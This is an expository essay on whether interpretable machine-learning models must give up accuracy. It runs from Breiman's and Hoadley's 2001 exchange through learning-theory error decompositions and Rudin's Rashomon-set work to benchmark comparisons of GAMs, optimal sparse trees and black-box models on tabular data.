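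The difference ranges from about 1 percentage point for diabetes to 11 for handwritten digits, so even in Breiman's results, how much accuracy a readable model loses depends heavily on the problem. The single tree was the only kind of readable model he tested here, so the results are good evidence that a forest beats a single tree but don't show how a GAM would have done.

Breiman thought one could escape the dilemma by seeking accurate information instead of a simple model. His example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression on all 19 features was wrong for 17.4 percent of them, not much better than the 20.6 percent from predicting that everybody survives. Its weights suggested that features 7 and 11 mattered most, but logistic regression on those two alone was wrong for 22.9 percent. A random forest was wrong for only 12.3 percent. Breiman then shuffled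 the values of one feature at a time, and the forest's errors increased most for features 12 and 17. A forest using either of them alone was wrong for 14.3 percent. The weights of a readable model can therefore be a poor guide to a disease if the model predicts poorly. However, the forest's lead over logistic regression amounts to only about eight patients because the sample is so small.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac (now FICO), disputed the dilemma in a comment printed with Breiman's article. The company's clients insisted on models they could read, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a model before it was used. The company used scorecards, which divide each feature into ranges and give points for each range, so a scorecard is a GAM whose curves are made of steps. In the more elaborate products, a small decision tree first sorted customers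 into groups, each with its own scorecard. Hoadley gave these small trees an A++ for interpretability and considered the whole system very accurate.

Hoadley's best evidence was a model he named the Fat Scorecard, with 27 features and 162 weights. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had developed on the same data. He tried adding more features, up to 36, and adjustments for particular groups of customers, but neither improved performance on the test sample. The Fat Scorecard also beat a more traditional, thinner scorecard on test samples from one, two and three years later, so its size had not made it less reliable over time.

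Hoadley said he could not claim this would work for every dataset. His result also partly supports Breiman, because a typical scorecard at the company had about 15 features, and the Fat Scorecard was more accurate. Added complexity improved accuracy on these data only up to a point. The Fat Scorecard is also less informative than it looks, since only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant. A reader can see how each weight affects the score, but any single weight is weak evidence about borrowers.

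Hoadley joked about a "Ping-Pong theorem", in which Breiman could build a forest that beat Hoadley's best model after seeing its performance, and Hoadley's team could then build a better scorecard after seeing the forest's. He admitted that the new scorecard might need more features, ranges and groups, which would make it harder to read with each round. The contest therefore doesn't prove that a scorecard can keep up with a forest's accuracy without becoming less readable. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) sides with Hoadley and argues that later theory predicts what he observed.

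### A chart without measurements

In August 2016, fifteen years after Breiman's article, David Gunning presented plans by DARPA, the American defence research agency, for a programme on explainable AI to researchers who might apply for funding. His slides include a chart of the supposed conflict, with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal one. Deep learning is at the accurate end and decision trees are at the explainable end. The chart is headed "Explainability (notional)", and the slides give no measurements for any of the points. Gunning used it to show that DARPA wanted to fund methods that would be easier to explain while remaining about as accurate.

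In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) printed a version of the chart and again called it notional. They wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. But they argued that judging an explanation requires experiments with users, to measure how well they understand the system, whether they do their task better and whether they trust the system appropriately. The programme's first formal evaluations of this kind were in autumn 2018, two years after the chart first appeared.

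Even if the chart were based on measurements, it would still be flawed because it gives each method only one position. In Breiman's tests, the single tree was almost as accurate as the forest on diabetes but far less accurate on handwritten digits. Its height on the chart would therefore depend on the dataset, and its horizontal position would depend on the size of the tree.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues redrew the chart in 2020, calling it "tentative" and adding a region where they hoped explainable AI would improve the balance. Unlike DARPA, they said when the trade-off should appear: the relationship to be learned must be complex, each feature must take a wide range of values, and there must be enough data to train a complex model. They expected no trade-off when the data are well structured and the features are of high quality. Some industrial processes are like this, because physical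 limits keep the measurements within a narrow range. A complex model's extra flexibility then doesn't help and may do harm.

The same survey also uses the phrase "trade-off between interpretability and accuracy" for the choice between a simple account of how a system works and an exhaustive one. Here "accuracy" refers to the fidelity of the explanation rather than the predictive accuracy of the model. A doctor may get a rough summary of a network and an engineer a detailed one, but the network's predictions are the same for both.

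Researchers still start from the belief that interpretability and accuracy are in tension. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) does so, and proposes a tree that decides simple cases itself and passes complicated ones to a black box. Passing on more cases makes the combined system more accurate but less interpretable. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, calls the loss in performance from interpretability "well-known" and then measures where it arises. Its system decided 93.5 percent of the cases with interpretable rules. The average cost of its decisions was 9.1 percent higher than with XGBoost, a black-box ensemble of trees. Most of the increase came from the less certain cases, and the rules added essentially no cost for the more certain ones. The average cost can therefore be higher even when a readable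 rule is just as good for a large group of patients.

### The best model and the model one gets

In 2020, according to Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, nobody had yet formally studied the statistical cost of interpretability. They avoided the problem of defining it by studying what happens when somebody demands it. Let H be all the models that a developer would consider, and let H_I be those that count as interpretable for the people and the task at hand. Demanding an interpretable model means restricting the choice from H to H_I. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

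lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

A single tree is a forest with one tree, so the best possible forest cannot be less accurate than the best possible tree. This is the formal case for a trade-off, and no experiment can refute it, but the two may be equally accurate. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says the trade-off occurs when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and calls the accuracy that must then be given up the "price" of interpretability.

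The inequality is about the best model in each class, but a developer has to find a model using limited data and computing time. The error of the model she ends up with has four parts:

error = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

- Irreducible error remains whatever model she uses, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
- Approximation error is how much worse the best model in the class is than the best conceivable model. A straight line has a large approximation error if the true relationship is a curve.
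- Estimation error comes from having only a sample of patients. The model that fits the sample best usually isn't the one that would do best on all patients.
- Optimisation error comes from an incomplete search. The training procedure may stop at a model that fits the sample less well than another in the same class.

Dziugaite and colleagues count irreducible error as part of approximation error, which makes no difference when comparing two classes on the same task. The inequality guarantees only that the larger class has no more approximation error than the smaller one. The larger class can still have more total error because its estimation error is higher. In the invented example below, training always finds the model that fits the sample best, and the figures are percentage points above the irreducible error.

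| Data | Class | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Simple | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Little | Complex | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More | Simple | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| More | Complex | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With little data, the developer gets a better model by restricting herself to the simple class, but with more data the same restriction makes her model 1.4 points worse. In general, the restriction helps whenever it reduces estimation error by more than it increases approximation error. Estimation error shrinks as the data grow, but approximation error does not, so with enough data only approximation error matters.

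Breiman trained two logistic regressions on hepatitis data. The one that used all 19 features was wrong for 17.4 percent of patients, while the one that used only feature 12 was wrong for 15.7 percent, even though the logistic regressions that use only feature 12 are a subset of those that use all 19. The comparison makes the smaller model look slightly better than it is, because Breiman picked feature 12 after seeing how useful it was in the same data.

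### How much data it takes

A short argument connects estimation error to the amount of data. Suppose that, for every model in the class, the error on the sample is within g of the true error. Training picks the model with the lowest error on the sample, so

true error of the chosen model ≤ its sample error + g ≤ sample error of the best model + g ≤ true error of the best model + 2g

If g is 3 percentage points, the chosen model is at most 6 points worse than the best one in its class. Statistical learning theory then gives a limit on g that grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks with the number of examples. For models that answer yes or no, the usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Consider the rules that call a patient sick if her temperature is above some cutoff. With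 one patient, a suitable cutoff gives either answer. With two patients of different temperatures, no cutoff makes the cooler one sick and the warmer one healthy, so the VC dimension is 1. If d is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples, g is at most roughly proportional to

√(d ÷ m)

Four times as much data halves this limit. If the estimation errors in the table shrank at the same rate, the complex class would match the simpler one once both errors had fallen by a factor of 1.5, which takes 2.25 times as much data. The "more data" figures assume a fall by a factor of five, which takes 25 times as much.

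The complex class can catch up sooner if it contains a nearly perfect model and the simple class does not. Its limit may then shrink in proportion to d ÷ m, without the square root. If the simple class has d = 10 and the complex one has d = 100, and we ignore the constants in both formulas, both limits are 10 percentage points at 1,000 examples. At 10,000, the limit is 3.2 points for the simple class and 1 point for the complex one. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this effect can far outweigh the advantage of having fewer models to choose from.

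These calculations fit the conditions that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues stated in words. A simple model class has a large approximation error when the relationship is complex, and plentiful, varied data keep the estimation error of a complex class small. When both conditions hold, requiring a readable model reduces accuracy.

However, the formulas only give upper bounds on estimation error, and the actual error can be much smaller. A class of models may have a huge VC dimension and still learn well from a particular kind of data. So a network's size alone doesn't show that it needs a vast number of patients to beat a scorecard.

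The theory of Dziugaite and colleagues doesn't cover random forests, because it assumes that training picks the one model in a class with the fewest errors on the sample, and developers don't build forests that way. Breiman found that removing 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. A forest averages over many such trees, so it is more stable than a single tree, though much harder to read. Part of the forest's advantage in Breiman's tests probably came from lower estimation error, whereas under the theory one would expect the simpler model to have the lower estimation error.

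Dziugaite and colleagues also acknowledge that they simplify how people judge interpretability. In their theory, a model is either interpretable or not, regardless of the training data. In practice, people disagree about whether they can follow a model, and developers often decide whether it is readable enough after looking at the trained version.

### When a readable rule is hard to find

A readable rule may exist, and the data may be sufficient to identify it, but the search can take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from computer science. The rule consists of three conditions joined by "or", each of which is a list of yes-or-no facts joined by "and":

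(fever and cough and not vaccinated) or (over 80 and short of breath) or (recent surgery and fever)

A person can easily apply this rule. But even when some rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find an accurate one in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which nobody has shown.

The search becomes feasible if the developer accepts a less readable answer. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of short conditions that must all hold. Each condition takes one fact from each bracket and joins them with "or". Here the list would include "fever or over 80 or recent surgery" and "cough or short of breath or fever". With 20 features, each present or absent, there are 40 possible facts and so 40³ = 64,000 possible short conditions. An algorithm can start with all of them and delete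 every condition that some positive case violates. The remaining list fits the data, but it may contain thousands of conditions, and few people would call it interpretable.

In this example, restricting the learner to readable rules adds no approximation error, because a perfect readable rule exists. The restriction also lowers the amount of data needed. For 20 features, the standard guarantees require about 100 times as many examples for the long lists as for the short rules. The only drawback of requiring a readable rule is the extra computation.

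Practical methods have a similar problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that GOSDT, which produces smaller and more readable decision trees than traditional methods do, needs up to 100 times as much computing time. A developer short of time may therefore settle for a less accurate readable model and blame interpretability for the lost accuracy, even though a longer search would have found a better model.

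### Are expressive models inherently harder to interpret?

The argument about classes doesn't explain why a person can't understand the best model in the larger class. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) try to explain why in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They call one type of model more expressive than another if it can approximate every function that the other can. Expressive models are useful when the function is unknown or very complicated, as with the structure of language. But they argue that a highly complex model is uninterpretable by definition, because interpreting a model means being able to work out or approximate what it does.

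At the other extreme, Newton's law of gravity has a single adjustable number, the strength of gravity. A physicist can tell from the law's form alone that closed orbits are possible, whatever that number is, but the law can't represent much else. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can represent a vast range of functions, but its individual numbers don't mean anything to a reader.

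This is a good argument about what a person can follow, but it implies a trade-off with accuracy only if the task needs the extra expressiveness. Newton's law is both readable and very accurate because the relationship it describes is simple. Conversely, Gambhir and colleagues discuss a table that stores every training example with its answer, which can match any dataset perfectly but cannot predict new cases. They recommend choosing the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the features of interest, which assumes that such a model will often be adequate.

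An expressive class also contains simple models. For example, a neural network whose weights are all zero is easy to understand. The argument therefore holds only if training produces one of the complicated models in the class, as it usually does when nothing in training rewards simplicity.

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, which they define as the ability to connect a model to what scientists already know. For example, astronomers describe how dark matter is distributed around a galaxy with a short formula whose parameters they fit to simulations. They understand how the formula works, but they can't explain why it has that form. A scientist can therefore have an interpretable model and still lack the understanding she wanted, in which case giving up accuracy for interpretability would gain her little.

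How models rank by interpretability also depends on who ranks them. Gambhir and colleagues place ensembles of decision trees towards the interpretable end, next to simple linear models, while Breiman gave such ensembles an F for interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues warn that their ranking is subjective.

### A linear model that nobody can read

Charts of the trade-off put linear models near the explainable end. Lipton objects that whether they belong there depends on which kind of transparency one wants. A person can't step through a linear model with very many features. Linear models have a more transparent training procedure than deep networks, but they often need heavily processed inputs to match deep networks' performance, and those inputs make the models' parts harder to understand. Lipton therefore says the choice is often between two kinds of transparency. In his work on medical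 records that track patients over time, linear models approached the accuracy of neural networks only with such inputs.

Breiman's article gives an extreme example, in which the task is to recognise handwritten digits from postal codes. Each image has 256 pixels. One method multiplies pixel values together in groups of up to four, then separates the digits with a weighted sum of the pixels and products, about 186 million terms in all. This model is linear in these terms. It misclassified 4.1 percent of the test images, compared with 5.1 percent for a neural network designed for these data, 6.2 percent for a forest and 17.1 percent for a single tree. The most accurate of the four models was therefore linear, but it had too many terms for a person to read.

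Engineered features can be easy to understand. Hoadley's company turned 24 monthly bills and payments into features such as the number of times in six months that a customer was more than two months late. A loan officer can understand that feature better than the raw figures. The company had to pay experts to design such features, but they made its model both more accurate and easier to understand. Automatically added terms can also make linear models more accurate, but they usually make them harder to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that these terms helped linear models capture curved relationships, but the number of terms became very large.

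Lipton adds that deep networks have an advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn internal representations that people can visualise or use to find similar cases. Linear models seem to have a better record in helping scientists study the natural world, but he knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so. He also worries that choosing a transparent model to gain doctors' trust in the short term may conflict with the long-term goal of improving patients' health, if a less transparent model would have made better predictions.

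## Why a simple model often matches a complex one

Giving up transparency for the sake of patients' health makes sense only if the less transparent model predicts better. With tables of data it often doesn't, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues have tried to explain why. They start from Breiman's observation, in the same article where he described the trade-off, that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give very different accounts of the same crime.

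### Counting the good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned Breiman's observation into a definition. Let F be the class of models that a developer considers, and let loss(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a margin θ of the lowest:

Rashomon set = all f in F with loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + θ

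If the best model is wrong for 20 percent of patients and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong for at most 21 percent. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines the set by the loss on held-out data instead.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is this good:

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set ÷ size of F

Size means the number of models for a finite class and volume for a class with continuous parameters. Suppose a class contains the rules that call a patient sick if their temperature is above some cutoff between 36 and 41 degrees. If every cutoff from 37.5 to 38.5 does about equally well and the others do worse, the good rules cover 1 of the 5 degrees, so the ratio is 0.2. Allowing cutoffs from 30 to 50 degrees lowers the ratio to 0.05, although the good rules are the same. A ratio therefore means little unless the reader knows which models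 the class includes.

### From many good models to a simple one

With enough simple models, at least one might be good by chance alone. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are good, and the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000. Then about 460 simple models are enough for a 99 percent chance that at least one is good.

Real ratios are far too small for this argument to work. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for decision trees with seven levels, and even the ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰. A full tree of this depth has 128 leaves (the ends of its branches), which can be labelled yes or no in about 3 × 10³⁸ ways, nearly all of them absurd. At a ratio of 10⁻³⁹, a random sample would need almost 5 × 10³⁹ trees. Simple models must therefore be much better placed among the complex ones than a random sample would be. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge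 that nobody would choose a simple class at random, and their main theorem instead assumes that simple models lie close to complex ones.

The distance between two models measures how much their predictions differ overall. A ball of radius δ is the set of all models within distance δ of a central one. The argument then has three steps:

1. Every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ.
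2. The Rashomon set is large enough to hold B balls of radius δ that don't overlap.
3. Each ball contains the simple model close to its centre, so the Rashomon set contains at least B different simple models.

The theorem also assumes that the simple class is part of the complex one, that the loss on a single case never exceeds some number b, and that the loss changes smoothly. Smoothly means that if two models are a distance d apart, their losses on any case differ by at most K × d, for some fixed K. With n training examples, there is then a probability of more than 1 − ε that each of these simple models satisfies

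|true loss − training loss| ≤ 2K × C + b × √(ln(2 ÷ ε) ÷ (2n))

Here C is the Rademacher complexity of the simple class, which measures how well its models can fit random labels. Because the class is simple, C is usually small, so the simple models should do almost as well on new patients as on the training data.

Most of the work in this theorem is done by step 1. The best complex model has a simple neighbour too, and smoothness alone gives

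loss of the simple neighbour ≤ lowest loss + K × δ

If K × δ is at most θ, the neighbour is in the Rashomon set, however small the set is. For example, a rule that agrees with the best complex model on 98 percent of patients can have an error rate at most 2 percentage points higher. The size of the set matters when simple models are slightly farther away. If the loss is nearly flat over a wide region, a whole ball can fit inside the set even though K × δ exceeds θ.

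Semenova and colleagues list results from approximation theory on how closely simple models can match complex ones. One result concerns functions that are constant on each of N fixed pieces of the input space, much as a decision tree is constant on each leaf. These can approximate a broad class of functions of d features with an error at most proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving this error bound takes 2^d times as many pieces, which is 1,024 times as many with ten features. A decision tree can therefore approximate almost any function if it has enough leaves, but it may need thousands, which is too many for a person to read.

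Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider the closeness assumption reasonable because developers already keep complex trees shallow enough to avoid overfitting (learning the accidents of the training data). On a FICO dataset of loan applicants, a single tree with seven leaves was right about 72 percent of the time, roughly as often as boosted trees and a neural network. Approximation theory alone could not have shown that seven leaves would be enough, but this result is good evidence that the assumption holds for that dataset.

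### How noise helps simple models

Rudin and her colleagues trace the abundance of good models in medicine, lending and criminal justice to noise, meaning randomness in the labels. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years depends partly on events that nobody can foresee, such as whether he finds a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this leads to simpler models:

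1. Noise raises the variance of the loss. If a mistake counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, a model with error rate e has a variance of e × (1 − e). A model that is wrong for 10 percent of people has a variance of 0.09. If chance flips 20 percent of the labels, the same model is wrong for 26 percent (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and the variance rises to 0.19.
2. Higher variance makes the training error a worse guide to the error on new cases. The limit on the difference between them contains a term proportional to √(variance ÷ n), which grows by about 46 percent in this example if nothing else changes.
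3. The developer notices the difference through cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. She responds by choosing a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is near-best, because each extra level of a tree creates many more bad trees than good ones. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as trees became deeper or linear models used more features.

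The last step is weaker than it seems because shallow trees are a subset of deep ones. By the same cutoff, they can include a larger share of good models but not a larger number. The developer in step 3 could also reduce the variance with a random forest, which isn't readable. Semenova and colleagues found that noise also led cross-validation to choose smaller ensembles of boosted trees, but a smaller ensemble may still be a black box.

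More data also weakens the effect, as in the earlier analysis of estimation error. With 100 times as many examples, the term in step 2 shrinks to a tenth of its size.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the model class fixed at trees with up to four levels and flipped up to 25 percent of the labels in 12 datasets. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose with the noise. Noise can therefore increase the number of good models even if the developer does not simplify anything. The researchers say the evidence for this link comes mostly from experiments like this one, because they don't yet have tight theoretical bounds.

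### The pattern in 52 datasets

In their 2019 paper, Semenova and colleagues tested the theory on 38 classification datasets from the public University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository. They ran five algorithms on each: logistic regression, single trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines, which here draw a smooth boundary between the classes. They set θ at 5 percentage points. Where the Rashomon ratio was large, the five algorithms' training scores were within about 5 points of each other, and each algorithm's score on new data was within about 5 points of its training score. But the algorithms sometimes did equally well even when the estimated ratio was small.

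In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest, as a rule of thumb, that developers run several very different algorithms before starting a long search for a readable model. If the algorithms score about the same, a simple model that is just as accurate probably exists, and the search is worthwhile.

The rule takes little effort to apply, but two of the five algorithms in the experiment can produce readable models themselves. If logistic regression or a small tree is about as accurate as the forest, the developer already has a readable model, and the rule only suggests that she might find a simpler one. The five-point margin is also generous. By that standard, Breiman's single trees matched his forests on three of the five datasets in the earlier table, including breast cancer, where the tree made twice as many errors.

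Semenova and colleagues also tracked the error and the Rashomon ratio as they enlarged the class of models. They used trees with one to seven levels for the 38 classification datasets, and polynomials of degree one to eight for 14 more datasets with a numeric target. At first, enlarging the class lowers the training error while the ratio stays about the same or grows. Then the error stops falling and the ratio drops sharply. With error on the horizontal axis and the ratio on the vertical one, the curve looks like the Greek letter Γ. Its corner, the "Rashomon elbow", marks the simplest class that reaches the low error. All 52 datasets showed all or part of this curve.

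This result is weaker than it sounds. Each class contains the previous one, so the lowest training error can't rise, and the number of possible trees grows rapidly with every level, which tends to lower the ratio. Partial curves also count, so almost any dataset would have fit.

The elbow came at a tree depth of one level for a version of a dataset about nursery-school applications, three for one about recognising skin in images, and four for an artificial logic puzzle. A tree with four levels has at most 16 leaves, which a person can read. Choosing the class at the elbow either improved performance on new data or made no difference. But this part of the study compared trees only with deeper trees, so a forest might have done better.

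### Manholes in New York

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin argues that when many models predict about equally well (a large Rashomon effect), some of them are likely to be interpretable, so there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. She says she learned this from practice. In 2007 she began working on a project to predict which manholes in New York would catch fire or explode. The data included records from the 1880s and trouble tickets that dispatchers had typed in shorthand. Whatever her team tried, boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression.

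The power company's engineers could also discuss the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the dataset and refine the problem. Rudin concludes that interpretability made the whole project more accurate. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues (2012), in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, explain that they chose features that meant something to engineers partly for this reason.

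The team also built a tool that collected everything known about a manhole on one page. Before that, studying a single manhole had taken several days. In *Report cards for manholes*, Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2009) used the tool to remove outliers and features that only appeared to be predictive.

Rudin gives no figure for the gain in accuracy, and some of it may have come from the report cards, which display the data and would also be useful with a black box. Still, the case suggests a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out. If understanding the model lets engineers correct the data, a readable model that at first only matches a black box may lead to a more accurate one.

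### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so the label involves no chance. She classes computer vision and language as noiseless, and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both. Imitating a black box is noiseless too, because the same input always gives the same output. Rudin and her co-authors therefore expect a simple imitation of a black box to lose accuracy, even where a simple model trained on the real labels would not.

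However, noise is only a rough guide to whether a simple model will match a complex one. The labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have almost no noise, but Rudin and colleagues point out that nearly every method does well on it because the digits look so different from each other. Predicting the next word of a text is noisy, since many words could follow, but large networks still do it far better than simple models because they train on so much text that they can learn complicated patterns despite the noise. The amount of data and the complexity of the true pattern seem to matter as much as noise.

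Even where a good simple model exists, the developer has to find it. Breiman's tree-building method, CART, chooses one split at a time and never goes back to correct a bad one. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different parts of the data. In an example from their 2021 survey, which uses another logic puzzle, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69 percent of test cases correctly. GOSDT, which searches for the best balance between errors and leaves, found a tree with 9 leaves that classified 73 percent correctly.

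The theorem also uses "simple" in a technical sense, to describe a class with few models or little flexibility. A list of 100 huge neural networks is a very simple class by this standard, even though nobody can understand any of the networks. The theorem supports interpretability only if the developer picks a simple class of models that people can understand.

Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, so GAMs and carefully optimised trees qualify. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because he had only linear models and CART trees in mind. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues deny that this trade-off is general, but they say there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity (using few features or rules), especially for very small models. Whether interpretability reduces accuracy can therefore depend on whether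 the user needs a rule she can memorise or has time to read a page.

Rudin is an author of all the main papers behind this theory. Comparisons by other researchers are therefore an important check on it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The Rashomon effect also has a drawback. When many models are equally accurate, the explanations for their predictions may differ. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues trained several types of model on the FICO data. The four below had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.81. Like Breiman, they then shuffled the values of one feature at a time. The table shows how much each model's loss rose, which indicates how heavily the model relies on that feature.

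| Model | Outside estimate of risk | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The share of the credit limit in use matters most in the logistic regression and not at all in the additive model. An outside estimate of risk probably reflects how much of their credit people use, so a model can take the same information from either feature. So although a readable model shows exactly how it reaches its answers, it is weak evidence about why borrowers default.

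One remedy is to look at all the good models together. The 2021 survey describes a method that reports the lowest and highest importance of a feature across the Rashomon set. For the share of the credit limit in use, importance ranges from 0 to 23 percent across the four models above, and the full range cannot be narrower. If a feature's lowest importance were well above zero, every good model in the class would rely on it. That would be a much stronger finding than a high score in one model, although it would not prove that the feature causes defaults.

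This requires finding the whole Rashomon set. The program TreeFARMS can list all the near-best small decision trees for a dataset, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing a Rashomon set is generally intractable.

When a list of good models is available, an expert can choose from it. TreeFARMS produced 1,365 good decision trees for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and users can browse them in an interactive display. With a similar list for pneumonia, a doctor could reject every tree that treats asthma as a sign of low risk. But if she picks a tree because it agrees with her existing beliefs, it gives her no new evidence for them.

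Good models can also disagree about individual people. The 2023 paper by Semenova and colleagues gives an upper limit on the average share of cases for which two models in the Rashomon set give different answers, counting models that always agree as one:

average disagreement ≤ 2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ

where e is the error rate of the best model. With θ at 1 percentage point, the limit is about 13 percent if the best model is wrong for 5 percent of people, and about 45 percent if it is wrong for 30 percent. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but in the experiment with flipped labels it tended to rise with noise on most of the datasets. The noise that makes an accurate readable model more likely to exist thus also makes it more likely that another model, just as accurate, would give the same patient a different answer.

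## Interpretable models against black boxes on tables of data

Rudin and her colleagues expect a readable model to be nearly as accurate as the best black box on most noisy tables of data. Breiman trained random forests and single decision trees on the same records and compared their scores on new cases. The forests did better on all ten datasets, but single trees were a weak choice to represent readable models, since newer readable models are often much more accurate.

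### How newer interpretable models gain accuracy

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves by boosting, which builds a model out of many small corrections. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days its patients will stay, and half of them are over 70:

1. The model starts by predicting the average stay for everybody, say 5 days.
2. The training procedure fits a tiny decision tree to the errors, using only age. Patients over 70 turn out to stay 3 days longer than predicted, and the others 3 days less.
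3. The model adopts only a fraction of this correction, such as a tenth. It now predicts 5.3 days for patients over 70 and 4.7 for the others.
4. The procedure does the same with blood pressure, using the errors that remain, and then with every other feature. Then it returns to age and goes round again, often thousands of times.

Each tree uses only one feature, so a developer can add up all the trees for age and plot them as a single curve. Each tree also corrects only a small fraction of the error, which matters when features are correlated. If older patients also tend to have higher blood pressure, a full correction for age would leave no effect to attribute to blood pressure. With small corrections, the model divides the effect between the two features.

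The resulting curve consists of steps, so it can follow a sudden change, such as at the age when hospitals begin to treat patients differently. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) cites evidence that the smooth curves of older GAMs miss such jumps. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, the first large comparison of ways to fit GAMs, found that boosting with small trees worked best unless the data had very many features.

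A GAM still fails when the effect of one feature depends on another. An EBM can therefore add terms for pairs of features, as the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues did:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Adding terms for pairs of features to an additive model improves accuracy but makes the model harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that a prediction no longer splits into one contribution per feature, and that no single plot shows what a feature does. In its bicycle rental example, a reader has to combine one curve with seven heat maps to find the effect of the hour.

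The paper proposes locally additive models, which give a feature several curves and use conditions on other features to choose between them. In one dataset, rentals peak at the morning and evening commutes on working days, but have one broad peak around midday on days off. A plain GAM averages these patterns into one curve, while a locally additive model keeps them as separate curves in the same plot. On these data, it reduced the difference in error between a plain GAM and a GAM with pairwise interactions by 83 percent. Across 24 datasets, it never did worse than the plain GAM, and it matched or beat an EBM with pairwise interactions on more than half.

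The plots take some care to read. The curve for temperature changes with the hour, so the prediction can jump at a certain hour even where the hour's own curve is flat. The paper marks these jumps with dotted lines. Every case also gets its own combination of curves. Ten features with up to four curves each give a reader at most 40 curves to look at, but these can combine into about a million different additive models.

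Optimal sparse trees gain accuracy by a better search than CART's. GOSDT looks for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of leaves

where λ is a price that the developer sets for each leaf. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has 7 leaves and is wrong for 28 percent of cases, so its value is 0.35. A tree with 35 leaves has a value of at least 0.35 even if it makes no errors, so the program can skip all trees of that size or larger. It can also abandon a partly built tree as soon as its leaves and the errors in its finished branches add up to 0.35. By ruling out trees in bulk, the program can prove that no other tree has a lower value on the training data. The search works with yes-or-no features, so the developer first has to turn a number such as age into questions like "over 70?".

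Black boxes help build some of these readable models. Recent versions of GOSDT use an ensemble of trees to guide the search, and the locally additive method first trains a black box to find which features depend on each other. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) chooses feature pairs for a GAM in a similar way.

### Results against forests, boosted trees and neural networks

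The results below suggest that a model can be both interpretable and accurate on the loan applicant data that FICO released in 2018 for a competition in explaining black boxes. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought this was impossible.

| Model | Can a person follow it? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | No | 72.3% | 0.789 |
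| Neural network with 8 layers | No | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | No | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| GAM with 11 of the 23 features | Yes | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |

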